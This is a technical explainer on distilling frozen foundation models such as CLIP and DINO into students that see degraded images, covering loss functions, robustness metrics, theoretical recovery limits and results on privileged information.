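# Distilling a frozen foundation model into a student that sees degraded inputs

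## Teacher, student and degraded input: the basic setup

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to reproduce the responses of another, the teacher. One variant gives the two networks different versions of the same input. The teacher, a large pretrained model whose weights stay fixed, receives a clean photograph, recording or text. The student receives a degraded copy, and training pushes its response towards the teacher's response to the original. If this works, the student responds to a blurred photograph much as the teacher responds to the sharp original, without anyone having to label blurred photographs.

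The teachers are mostly foundation models, large models that developers train once on broad data and others reuse for many tasks. CLIP, from OpenAI, learned to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space. It was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026). Meta's DINO models learn from images alone. SAM, also from Meta, outlines the objects in an image. Foundation models can perform well on new tasks without any change to their weights. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) attached a small object detector to a DINO model with 7 billion parameters, trained only the detector, and narrowly beat systems whose developers had retrained the whole network.

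### What goes wrong on bad images

These models are trained mostly on reasonably good images, and their accuracy drops when the input is worse. *LR0.FM* (Pathak, Marjit and colleagues, 2025) tested 66 versions of ten foundation models on 15 classification datasets, with the images shrunk to as little as 16 × 16 pixels and then scaled back up to the size the models expect. EVA-CLIP B/16, a relative of CLIP, classified 69.6% of images correctly at its normal 224 pixels, 65.2% at 64 pixels, 53.5% at 32 pixels and 28.1% at 16 pixels.

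Noise and missing pixels can do more damage. In *Inverse Problems Leveraging Pre-trained Contrastive Representations* (2021), Ravula, Jordan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on an unmodified CLIP network's responses to distorted images from 100 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. The classifier reached 75.2% accuracy with light random noise, but only 7.7% with noise five times as strong and 14.5% with 90% of the pixels blacked out. CLIP's responses no longer held the class in a form that a simple classifier could use, even one trained on distorted images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Bao and colleagues, who found a matching pattern inside CLIP, where responses to different images become more alike as corruption gets more severe.

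The severity of the problem depends considerably on the model and the type of damage. *Align & Invert* (2025) compared DINOv2's responses to clean and damaged versions of 100 ImageNet images and found that they stayed close under blur and reduced resolution, even when the images looked very different. The sample was small, it covered two fairly benign kinds of damage, and close responses do not guarantee correct classification. Still, a student with a newer teacher may have less damage to correct for.

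The obvious remedy is to train on labelled images of the degraded kind, but such labels are scarce and expensive in medical imaging and remote sensing, where robustness matters most (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026, *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning*). Another remedy is to repair the image before passing it to the unmodified model. Pathak and colleagues tried this on 16-pixel images with five super-resolution programs, which fill in missing detail. All five lowered accuracy, which was 25.0% without repair and 20.9% with the best program.

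Much of the research concerns common corruptions, meaning damage from ordinary causes such as poor light, a moving camera, bad weather or file compression. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) contrasts these with adversarial noise, which an attacker computes to make a particular model fail. The standard test set is ImageNet-C, from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It consists of ImageNet's validation images with 15 kinds of corruption applied, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions fall into four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects.

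### Logits, features and distillation

A student needs a target to copy, and there are two usual places to get one. The first is the end of a classifier, where the network gives every class a score. These scores are the logits, and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities. For example, suppose a made-up classifier gives logits of 5 for heron, 2 for stork and 0 for bucket. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%; at temperature 5 they are about 52%, 29% and 19%. The order is the same, but the probability of stork, which reflects its resemblance to heron, is now large enough for a student to learn from.

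The student can also copy the teacher's features, the long lists of numbers a network computes before it produces logits. A vision transformer, the architecture behind most current foundation models, cuts the image into patches and computes one feature vector for each patch and usually one more for the whole image. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches gives 196 patch vectors, each with 768 numbers in the common "base" model size. DINO has no built-in list of classes, so a student of DINO normally copies features.

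Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, defined distillation as training a small model to match the probabilities, or "soft targets", that a large model or the average of several produces for a set of training examples at a high temperature $T$. The small model uses the same temperature during training and a temperature of 1 afterward. Where correct labels exist, they found it useful to add a second loss, with a lower weight, for predicting them. The gradients from the soft targets shrink as $1/T^2$, so they multiplied these gradients by $T^2$ to keep the balance between the two losses steady.

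"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" argues for training a small model on soft targets, the probabilities a larger model gives to each class, because the probabilities of wrong answers carry information that a bare label leaves out. A good model gives a photograph of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far larger chance than of being a carrot. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained on labels alone made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft targets, it made 74. Only the large network had trained on digits shifted by up to two pixels, so the soft targets alone seem to have passed on some tolerance for shifts. The degraded-input setup reverses this arrangement, with the student seeing disturbed images and the teacher seeing clean ones.

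Feature targets came soon after. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces them to FitNets, a 2015 method that matched the hidden layers of the teacher and student.

### One training step

Alexis and colleagues' version is about as plain as the method gets. They start with two copies of the same pretrained DINO model. One becomes the teacher and the other the student. A single step then goes like this:

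1. Take a clean image, crop it at random, perhaps flip it, and resize it to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Make a copy and damage it, for instance by blacking out 90% of the pixels.
3. Run the teacher on the clean image and the student on the damaged copy.
4. Compute the mismatch between the two sets of features. In the simplest form this is the squared distance between the two whole-image vectors; Alexis and colleagues add the patch vectors and the patterns of attention, which record how heavily the network weights each patch.
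5. Change the student's weights slightly, in the direction that reduces the mismatch. Leave the teacher's weights alone.

With $x$ for the clean image, $D$ for the damage, $f_\phi$ for the teacher and $f_\theta$ for the student, the simplest form of training looks for student weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert f_\theta(D(x)) - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2.$$

Each step averages over a batch of 128 images. With about 130,000 images and 25 passes through them, training takes roughly 25,000 steps. Training uses no labels. At the first step the two networks are identical and would produce the same output for a clean image, so the initial mismatch comes entirely from the degradation.

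After training, the teacher and the clean images are no longer needed. The user passes a degraded image to the student and adds whatever the task requires on top of the student, such as a small classifier. Training this added part usually takes some labels, but far fewer than training a network from scratch.

The method needs clean images and a known way of degrading them for distillation, but it can do without clean data for the eventual task. Alexis and colleagues motivate it with fields where clean data is scarce or missing. They distilled the student on 130,000 clean everyday photographs, then adapted it to aerial scenes and tissue slides using only distorted images from those fields.

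Other methods vary the teacher, the loss or the set of weights being trained. Ravula and colleagues' earlier method, contrastive inversion, uses CLIP as the teacher and a contrastive loss. Cross-quality distillation matches class probabilities. Pathak and colleagues freeze the student's original weights as well as the teacher's, and train only some added vectors, which add about 5 million parameters to a model of 150 million.

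### How this differs from compression

Most distillation is instead meant to reduce the computation a model needs. Siméoni and colleagues distilled their 7-billion-parameter model into a family of smaller ones for this purpose. Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, compressed a large image classifier into a standard one that needs roughly a tenth of the computation. In compression, the student is smaller than the teacher and both receive the same input. A student that sees degraded inputs is often the same size as its teacher and needs as much computation to run. Ravula and colleagues describe their student's task as extracting the same high-level information from less data.

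Beyer and colleagues found that distillation works best when teacher and student receive identical views of each image, including the same crop and augmentations. Giving the student a degraded copy deliberately departs from this, but the crop and orientation can still match. Ravula and colleagues crop and flip each image once, give the result to the teacher, and give a degraded copy of it to the student. Both networks then see the same scene in the same position. With separate crops, the student might have to reproduce the features of a bird outside its own frame, which it couldn't learn to do by training on blurred images.

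Beyer and colleagues also gave the teacher a 224-pixel image and the student the same crop at 160 pixels. The student reached 80.49% on ImageNet and ran about twice as fast as a student given 224-pixel images. Their aim was speed, but this is a borderline case of degraded-input distillation, since the lower resolution mildly degrades the student's input.

### Frozen teacher and precomputed target

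A frozen teacher's weights do not change during distillation, but it still runs at every step, and its output changes with the crop. A precomputed target is a teacher output computed once per image, then stored and reused for the rest of training. Papers use "fixed" for both, which makes them easy to confuse. Beyer and colleagues use "fixed teacher" to mean a precomputed target. Ravula and colleagues describe the teacher's representations as fixed, meaning that its weights are frozen, and suggest fine-tuning the teacher as a possible way around this.

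Beyer and colleagues' poor results with a "fixed teacher" are not evidence against frozen weights, because the successful students in the same experiments also learned from a teacher whose weights didn't change. On ImageNet, the fixed-teacher student began to overfit after about 600 passes through the data, while students that saw the same new crops as the teacher kept improving. On a small dataset of flowers, precomputed targets gave a lower training loss but worse accuracy on new images.

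Precomputing the teacher's outputs saves computation, and it may do less harm when the student's input is degraded. The teacher sees only the clean crop, so one stored output is a correct target for any number of noisy or blurred copies of that crop. If the student's crop changes, the stored output is no longer correct. The student might still overfit if precomputing limits it to a few distinct crops.

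### How researchers measure the result

Clean accuracy is the share of undamaged test images that a model classifies correctly. It shows how much performance on these images, if any, a student has lost by learning to handle damaged ones.

Zero-shot performance is a model's performance on a task it was not specifically trained for. For CLIP and related models, the tester writes each class name into a phrase such as "a photo of a heron", computes the text's vector, and picks the class whose vector best matches the image's. Pathak and colleagues' figures for EVA-CLIP are zero-shot.

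A linear probe tests features more directly. The researcher freezes the network and trains one linear layer on top of it. In *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), that layer maps the features to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The meaning of the score depends heavily on the images used to train the probe. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) trains the probe on clean images and tests it on corrupted ones, which measures whether the features stay close to their clean-image values. Ravula and colleagues trained theirs on distorted images, which is an easier test because it measures only whether a linear layer can still recover the class from the features.

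For ImageNet-C the usual summary is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich add up a model's error rates over the five severities of one corruption $c$ and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a common classifier, has an mCE of 76.7, which means that its errors average about 77% of AlexNet's, not that it gets 76.7% of corrupted images wrong. A second measure, relative mCE, first subtracts each model's error on clean images, so it measures only the error that corruption adds. By that measure, ResNet is no more robust than AlexNet, because the newer networks did better on corrupted images only by doing better on all images.

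Models can also rank differently on clean accuracy and robustness. In Siméoni and colleagues' linear probes, Google's SigLIP 2 beat DINOv3 on clean ImageNet images, 89.1% to 88.4%. But on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, SigLIP 2 scored 30.0 and DINOv3 scored 19.6.

*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) computes mCE by dividing by the errors of a CLIP model instead of AlexNet's, so its values are not comparable with the original ones. Pathak and colleagues found a more serious problem with the simple ratio of degraded to clean accuracy. One small model scored 2.7% on a dataset of aircraft and 1% at 16 pixels, which is no better than guessing, but its robustness ratio of 37% was among the higher scores in their comparison.

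Hendrycks and Dietterich meant ImageNet-C to test models on corruptions they were not trained on. They discourage training on its 15 corruption types and ask anyone who does to say so. This matters for distillation because step 2 of the training procedure involves choosing how to degrade the inputs, and Gaussian noise, an obvious choice, is one of the 15 types.

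## What a student can recover from a damaged input

Any degradation may erase information that the teacher's response depends on. Several clean images may produce the same degraded image, which is all the student receives. This limits how closely any student can match its teacher, even with unlimited capacity and training data.

### The best student outputs an average

Write $z = D(x)$ for the degraded input. Let $m(z)$ be the average of the teacher's features over all the clean images that could have produced $z$, each weighted by how likely it is:

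$$m(z) = \mathbb{E}[f_\phi(x) \mid z]$$

Now add and subtract $m(z)$ inside the squared error. For a given $z$, the student's output and $m(z)$ are both constants, while $f_\phi(x) - m(z)$ averages to zero. The cross term therefore disappears, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert f_\theta(z) - f_\phi(x)\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert f_\theta(z) - m(z)\rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\lVert f_\phi(x) - m(z)\rVert^2.$$

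Training can reduce only the first term on the right, which reaches zero when the student outputs $m(z)$. The second term measures how much the teacher's features vary among clean images that share a degraded version, and it doesn't depend on the student's weights. *Distillation of Discrete Diffusion by Exact Conditional Distribution Matching* (2025) uses the same result for diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise in steps.

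A student that copies class probabilities usually trains on the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the teacher gives class $y$ the probability $q_x(y)$ and the student gives it $p_z(y)$, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q_x \,\Vert\, p_z) = \sum_y q_x(y)\log\frac{q_x(y)}{p_z(y)}.$$

Let $\bar q_z$ be the average of the teacher's probabilities over the possible clean images. Splitting the logarithm at $\bar q_z$ and averaging over those images gives

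$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_x \Vert p_z) \mid z\big] = \mathrm{KL}(\bar q_z \Vert p_z) + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q_x \Vert \bar q_z) \mid z\big].$$

Again, only the first term depends on the student, and it is zero when the student outputs the average. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove this for language models and identify the remaining term as a conditional mutual information. For images, this is how much the clean image would still reveal about the teacher's answer once the degraded image is known. They also prove that the averaged distribution is, on average, at least as uncertain as the teacher's own, so a student that is as confident as its teacher is overconfident where damage has removed relevant information.

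### Two photographs with the same blurred version

Suppose a photograph of a heron and a photograph of a stork blur to the same image, and the two are equally common. The teacher gives the original photographs feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other. The student minimizes its average squared error by outputting the midpoint of the two vectors, which has length $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$ and a squared distance of 0.5 from each vector.

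The student loses less if the teacher's vectors for the two birds are more alike. With an inner product of 0.8, their midpoint has length 0.95 and the remaining error is 0.1. The student can still output what the two vectors have in common, which may be enough to distinguish both birds from a bucket. Some methods force the student's vectors to length 1. The best output for the original pair then has the same direction as the midpoint, but the error rises to about 0.59, and the output's length can no longer indicate uncertainty.

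Suppose the teacher assigns heron and stork probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for the first photograph, and 0.01 and 0.99 for the second. The best student assigns 0.5 to each bird for both photographs. The remaining KL divergence is $\log 2$ minus the teacher's entropy, or $0.693 - 0.056 \approx 0.64$ nats.

These figures also depend on how common each clean image is. If the heron photograph is nine times as common as the stork, the best student gives heron a probability of 0.892, and the remaining squared error in the feature version falls to 0.18. On a heavily degraded image, the ideal student therefore favours whatever was frequent in its training data, which is right only if the same things are frequent in deployment.

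A training loss that stops falling therefore doesn't show that the student is too small or needs more training. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports such a plateau with two copies of one language model, where only the teacher copy could read a reference solution. The KL divergence between them dropped in the first few steps and then stayed near its starting level. When a separate teacher read the same input as the student, the divergence fell steadily.

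### When exact recovery is possible

Ravula and colleagues give a condition under which nothing is left over. If two training images have the same degraded version, the teacher must give them the same features. In symbols, for all training images $x_i$ and $x_j$,

$$D(x_i) = D(x_j) \implies f_\phi(x_i) = f_\phi(x_j).$$

If the degradation removes only detail that the teacher's features don't depend on, some function maps every degraded training image to the teacher's features for its clean original. A student that minimises the squared error over all functions will then match those features exactly, however many pixels the degradation destroys. For example, two photographs of the same heron that differ only in the ripples on the water can blur into one image without harm if the teacher's features don't depend on the ripples.

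The condition is weaker than it looks because it covers only the training set. Probably no two of the 126,689 training images have identical blurred versions, so the condition holds almost automatically, and a student could satisfy it by memorising. How well the student does on new images depends on whether the teacher gives similar features to images that are nearly indistinguishable after degradation, which the average $m(z)$ captures but the training-set condition doesn't.

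Ravula and colleagues train with a contrastive loss rather than plain squared error. Write $s_i$ for the student's vector for degraded image $i$ and $r_j$ for the teacher's vector for clean image $j$, all of length 1. The loss is

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\langle s_i, r_i\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\langle s_i, r_j\rangle/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a temperature, which they set to 0.1. The numerator pulls the student's vector towards the teacher's vector for the same image. The denominator, which they call the uniformity term once it is separated out, pushes it away from the teacher's vectors for other images. For vectors of length 1, the pull by itself is equivalent to squared error.

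Their Proposition 1 applies when the teacher's vectors minimise the uniformity term, which roughly means that they are spread as evenly as possible over the sphere. In that case, any student that minimises the contrastive loss reproduces the teacher's vector exactly for every training image.

The published proof has a gap, however. If a student vector's inner product with its target is $1-\delta$, replacing the target with the student vector can change the inner product with another teacher vector by as much as $\sqrt{2\delta}$, but the proof uses a bound of $\delta$. When $\delta$ is 0.02, the change can be ten times that bound. The conclusion holds if all the teacher's vectors are equally far apart and sum to zero. For a given inner product with the target, the push is then smallest when the student's vector is equally close to all the other teacher vectors, and the loss keeps falling until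 the student reaches the target. But this arrangement of $N$ vectors requires at least $N-1$ dimensions, and these training sets have far more images than the models have feature dimensions.

Real teachers don't spread their vectors evenly, since two images of herons should get similar features. The contrastive loss pushes the student's vector away from the vectors of other images, and when those are spread unevenly, the push moves the optimum away from the target. With only two training images, whose teacher vectors are at right angles, the loss is lowest when the student's vector points 45 degrees away from its target, in the direction away from the other image's vector. Ravula and colleagues nevertheless found that the contrastive loss produced better features for classification than squared error, so exact recovery is a poor guide to which loss is most useful.

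### Missing pixels and blurred letters

Blacking out 90% of an image's pixels can leave more for the student to use than blurring the image. A 224-pixel image has 50,176 pixels, so about 5,000 survive, scattered at random with their exact values. On average, each 16 × 16 patch keeps about 26. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so these samples are enough to determine the colours and outlines of anything more than a few pixels across. Two natural photographs that agree closely at 5,000 random points rarely show different animals. In Ravula and colleagues' test, a simple classifier using the student's features correctly classified 83% of such images.

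The student doesn't have to restore the missing pixels. When Ravula and colleagues filled them in with a program called Deep Decoder and then ran an ordinary classifier, accuracy was 20%. This comparison is somewhat unfair to restoration, because Deep Decoder fits each image separately, without training on other photographs.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes fine detail throughout the image. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the contrast of stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels by $\exp(-2\pi^2\sigma^2/P^2)$. With $\sigma = 5$, stripes that repeat every 100 pixels keep 95% of their contrast, so the outline of a large heron survives. Stripes that repeat every 6 pixels, about the spacing of the strokes in letters a dozen pixels high, keep roughly a millionth of theirs. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels,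 so rounding to the nearest level erases the contrast that remains.

Two signs with different words of the same length can therefore become nearly the same grey bar. If the teacher's features depend on the word, the best student outputs an average of the features for the possible words, weighted by how common each word is. If the features indicate only that there is a sign, the student may lose almost nothing. Severe masking would ruin text this small too, since a letter in a box of 8 × 12 pixels keeps only about ten of them. How much the student can recover depends on how large the relevant details are compared with the damage, and on whether the teacher's features contain those details.

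### Privileged information

The idea of a teacher with better inputs is older than foundation models. In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed learning using privileged information, where each training example comes with extra information that the model won't have at test time. In *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues (2015) give the example of a biopsy image with an oncologist's report. Their method, generalized distillation, trains a teacher on the privileged information, then trains a student on the ordinary input using a mixture of the teacher's soft targets and the correct labels. In the degraded-input setup, the clean image is the privileged information.

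Lopez-Paz and colleagues expected the main benefit to be learning from fewer examples. A learner's error falls in proportion to $1/n$ on an easy problem, where $n$ is the number of examples, and $1/\sqrt{n}$ on a hard one. Ignoring constants, a thousand examples at the fast rate are worth a million at the slow rate. If the privileged information makes the teacher's problem easy, and the student learns faster from soft targets than from labels, the student gains some of that speed. They assume the second condition, arguing that soft targets contain more information per example, but don't prove it.

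The results of the simulations depend heavily on the kind of information. In each simulation, the student is a simple linear classifier trained on 200 examples with 50 features each.

| Privileged information | Teacher's accuracy | Student without teacher | Student with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact distance from the class boundary, where the labels are noisy | 96% | 88% | 95% |
| Clean version of the student's noisy features | 90% | 68% | 70% |
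| The three features that matter, the same for every example | 98% | 89% | 97% |
| The three features that matter, different for each example | 96% | 55% | 56% |

The second row is the closest to a degraded image, and its two-point gain is not statistically significant. Lopez-Paz and colleagues explain that the noise is independent of the clean features, so there is nothing extra to transfer. More exactly, the noise is as strong as the signal, and a short calculation shows that no classifier using the noisy features can exceed 75% accuracy. Distillation could therefore recover at most 7 of the 22 points between the average accuracies of the teacher and the unaided student. In the first row, by contrast, the student could in principle compute the teacher's information from its own input, and it closed nearly the whole gap.

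In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) doubt that privileged information explains much of even the successful results. Lopez-Paz and colleagues had also taught a student to read handwritten digits shrunk from 28 × 28 to 7 × 7 pixels, using a teacher that received the full-size digits, and reported a clear gain with 300 or 500 examples. Provodin and colleagues found the gain at around 50 passes through the data, where the original experiment stopped, but it disappeared when they trained all the models for longer. The benefit in the first row of the table also faded as they added examples, and was gone by 2,000. On four real datasets, covering shopping, heart disease, asteroids and smoking or drinking, the teachers were more accurate, but their students were no better than models trained without a teacher.

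In theory, if the teacher's probabilities are correct, their average over the clean images that could have produced a degraded image equals the true frequency of each class given that degraded image. A student trained on enough labelled degraded images would learn the same frequencies. A teacher with better inputs can therefore reduce the number of labels the student needs to reach the best performance degraded images allow, but it can't raise that limit.

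When the teacher is a foundation model, the student usually has few labels or none, so learning faster is very useful. In another experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, which is closer to this situation, the student received small colour photographs with added noise, and only 300 of the 50,000 had labels. Distilling on those 300 didn't help, but using the teacher's soft targets for all 50,000 gave a significant improvement.

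### When a better-informed teacher makes a worse student

Online shops have a similar problem. A shop that ranks products by how likely a customer is to buy them has records of who clicked on what, but only after it has produced the ranking. In *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank*, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues (2022) gave such information only to the teacher. On three public ranking datasets, their students beat models trained without a teacher by 3.7% to 9.5% on a standard ranking score. Fewer than one in ten searches in the training data had any positive label, which may be why they found a benefit where Provodin and colleagues didn't.

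Giving the teacher more information did not always help the student, though. On Amazon's search logs, a teacher given data on which products customers had added to their carts scored 2.29 times as high as the baseline model, and a teacher given only click data scored 2.12 times as high. Their students scored 1.073 and 1.082 times the baseline, respectively. The difference between the students is small, but a controlled test on public data showed the same pattern. As the privileged feature became more predictive of the label, the student first improved and then got worse. In the extreme case, where the privileged feature is the label itself, the teacher just repeats the label, including its noise, and the student gains nothing from distillation.

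For linear models, Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues derive the student's error, apart from a small remainder, as

$$\frac{d_x\,(\sigma^2 + \lVert v\rVert^2 - \lVert v_p\rVert^2)}{n - d_x - d_p - 1} + \frac{d_x\,\lVert v_p\rVert^2}{n + m - d_x - 1}.$$

Here $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples, and $d_x$ and $d_p$ are the numbers of ordinary and privileged features. The label noise has variance $\sigma^2$, the features hidden from the student contribute variance $\lVert v\rVert^2$, and the teacher can account for $\lVert v_p\rVert^2$ of that. Each added privileged feature moves some variance from the first term to the second, where the unlabelled examples help average it out, but it also shrinks the first denominator, because the teacher has one more coefficient to estimate from the same labels. In one of the paper's simulations, the last and weakest of ten privileged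 features lowers the bracket in the first term from 226 to 225. Adding it makes the student worse unless the labelled examples outnumber the features by more than about 225.

A frozen foundation model avoids this problem because it doesn't estimate anything from the student's labels. But every detail that affects the teacher's features and is missing from the degraded image adds noise to the student's targets. The noise averages out over enough images, though the student may fit it when there are few.

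Recent work on language models has found similar harm. In *DOPD* (2026), students whose teacher had the final answer did worse than students trained without privileged information, while high-level hints about each step gave gains of 8.3 and 10.4 points. On a task with images, *VC-OPD* (2026) found that the teacher's score did not determine how well its student did. A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), cites relative losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length before answering.

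In the experiment with reference solutions, Yang, Qin and colleagues saw accuracy peak within 10 to 20 steps and then decline, and the student's outputs began to mention a "reference solution" that was never in its input. They attribute this to the gradients from individual examples, which push the student towards one particular solution. These effects cancel on average, but not necessarily over a single training run, so the student can memorise which solution goes with which problem. A student trained on blurred images could presumably memorise which clean photograph goes with each one.

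The most extreme case is in *PAST* (2026), which proves that a perfect teacher can teach a student nothing. The task is to produce a string of bits that are all the same. The student starts by choosing each bit with a fair coin flip, so with ten bits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees an extra bit that is hidden from the student and outputs it at every position, so it always succeeds. To the student, the hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the teacher's answers average to 50/50. The student's output is already 50/50, so training doesn't change it.

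Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach*, distinguish the potential of privileged information from its realization. The potential is the difference in error between a model that always has the information and one that never does. The realization is how much of that improvement remains when the model has to work without the information, for instance by averaging over the missing input. A large potential doesn't guarantee any gain, so a teacher's accuracy on clean images is weak evidence of its student's accuracy on degraded ones.

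Hossain and colleagues trained the student only where it had a reasonable chance of following the teacher. When their smallest model continued its own failed attempts at mathematics problems, it reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 77% for a teacher that could read the solution. When it continued successful attempts, the figures were 95% and 99%. They therefore distilled only on successful attempts, and gave the teacher another of the model's own attempts to read instead of the written solution. Their largest model, with 8 billion parameters, gained about 3.2 points on average across three competition tests, compared with 0.14 with ordinary self-distillation. The method generated about 16 times as much text during training in the two smaller models, and some of the gain may come from practising on correct solutions.

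## Matching the teacher's class probabilities

When the teacher is a classifier, its class probabilities are the simplest target. The two networks can differ in size, architecture and input resolution, as long as they predict over the same set of classes. The loss is the same as Hinton and colleagues', except that the teacher computes its logits from the clean image and the student from the degraded one.

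### The loss

Let $v$ be the teacher's logits for the clean image $x$, $u$ the student's logits for the degraded image $D(x)$, and $\sigma_T$ the softmax at temperature $T$. If the image has a correct label $y$, the usual loss is

$$-(1-\alpha)\log \sigma_1(u)_y + \alpha\, T^2\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\sigma_T(v)\,\Vert\,\sigma_T(u)\big).$$

The first term penalises the student for giving the correct class a low probability. The second penalises it for differing from the teacher's softened probabilities, and $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two terms. *Knowledge distillation across teacher architectures for compact diabetic retinopathy grading* (2026), which compresses a classifier for diabetic eye disease, puts 70% of the weight on the second term. Beyer and colleagues put all the weight on that term, so their loss also works on unlabelled images.

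As before, the factor $T^2$ makes up for the smaller gradients at high temperatures. These follow from the derivative of the KL divergence with respect to the student's logit for class $i$:

$$\frac{1}{T}\big(\sigma_T(u)_i - \sigma_T(v)_i\big) \approx \frac{u_i - v_i}{N T^2},$$

where $N$ is the number of classes. The approximation holds when $T$ is large compared with the logits and each network's logits average zero.

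Hinton and colleagues point out that distillation at a high temperature approximately minimises the squared difference between the teacher's and student's logits, with every class counting equally. At lower temperatures, classes with very low logits hardly matter. Lower temperatures helped when the student was too small to copy everything. On handwritten digits, a student with 30 units per layer did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, while students with 300 or more did about equally well at any temperature above 8.

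### Cross-quality distillation

In *Adapting Models to Signal Degradation using Distillation*, Su and Maji (2017) applied this idea to damaged images several years before CLIP and called it cross-quality distillation. Their teacher was a small network trained first on ImageNet and then on high-quality photographs of 200 bird species or 196 car models. The student had the same architecture.

The experiments covered several kinds of degradation. For low resolution, images were shrunk to 50 × 50 pixels and enlarged again. For lost colour, each photograph was replaced with a drawing of its edges. For poor alignment, the teacher saw the photograph cropped to the bird, while the student saw all of it. Some images were also warped elastically. On clean images, the teachers classified 67.0% of the birds and 59.3% of the cars correctly. The table gives accuracy on the degraded images.

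| Student's input | Teacher used directly | Labels, degraded images only | Labels, clean and degraded images | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, low resolution | 39.4% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 64.4% |
| Cars, low resolution | 7.6% | 41.6% | 47.3% | 48.8% |
| Birds, edges only | 1.9% | 29.2% | 32.5% | 34.1% |
| Cars, edges only | 4.2% | 45.5% | 51.3% | 51.5% |
| Birds, warped | 49.7% | 58.4% | 61.7% | 63.0% |
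| Birds, not cropped | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.6% | 64.4% |
| Birds, not cropped, low resolution | 24.9% | 46.2% | 51.7% | 52.7% |

Distillation was best in every row, but most of the recovery came from training on degraded images. Distillation added 3.4 to 7.2 points over training on degraded images with labels alone. In some rows, the strongest alternative was training on clean images first and degraded ones afterwards. Distillation beat the best alternative in each row by only 0.2 to 2.1 points. Su and Maji write that distillation halves the gap to clean-image performance in most cases, but by their own figures, it closes at least half of the gap that remains after training on degraded images in only three of the seven rows.

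The rows fit the earlier point that degrading the input matters only if it removes information the teacher relies on. Cars were harder than birds at low resolution, which removes badges and headlights but preserves plumage colours. Birds were harder than cars when the input contained only edges.

Su and Maji used a temperature of 10 and weighted the teacher's term 200 times as heavily as the label term for birds and 50 times as heavily for cars. Their loss has no $T^2$ factor, which would be 100 here, so these weights are equivalent to ordinary values of about 2 and 0.5 in a loss that includes it.

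The result on uncropped bird images is the most surprising, because a person would probably start by finding the bird. Other researchers lost 2.6 points when they used a detector instead of a hand-drawn box to find it. Distillation lost the same amount compared with cropped images, without using a detector at all. Su and Maji then measured how much each pixel affected the student's output. A larger share of that influence came from inside the bird's box than in a network trained on labels alone, so the student had apparently learned to ignore some of the background.

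### Noisy Student

Cross-quality distillation tries to recover the accuracy lost when inputs are degraded. Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used a similar setup to train a student that outperformed its teacher, even on clean images.

"Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification" first trained an EfficientNet-B7 classifier on ImageNet's labels to serve as the teacher. To select training images, it ran a much smaller ImageNet classifier, EfficientNet-B0, on about 300 million unlabelled photographs. It kept only images that this smaller model classified with confidence above 0.3, and balanced the classes, which left 130 million images including duplicates. The teacher computed class probabilities for clean versions of these images, and a larger student learned to reproduce those probabilities from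 distorted copies while also training on ImageNet's labels. Parts of the student were randomly switched off during training. The student then became the teacher for the next round. Accuracy on ImageNet was 87.6% after the first round, 88.1% after the second and 88.4% after the third, though the third round also used more unlabelled images per step.

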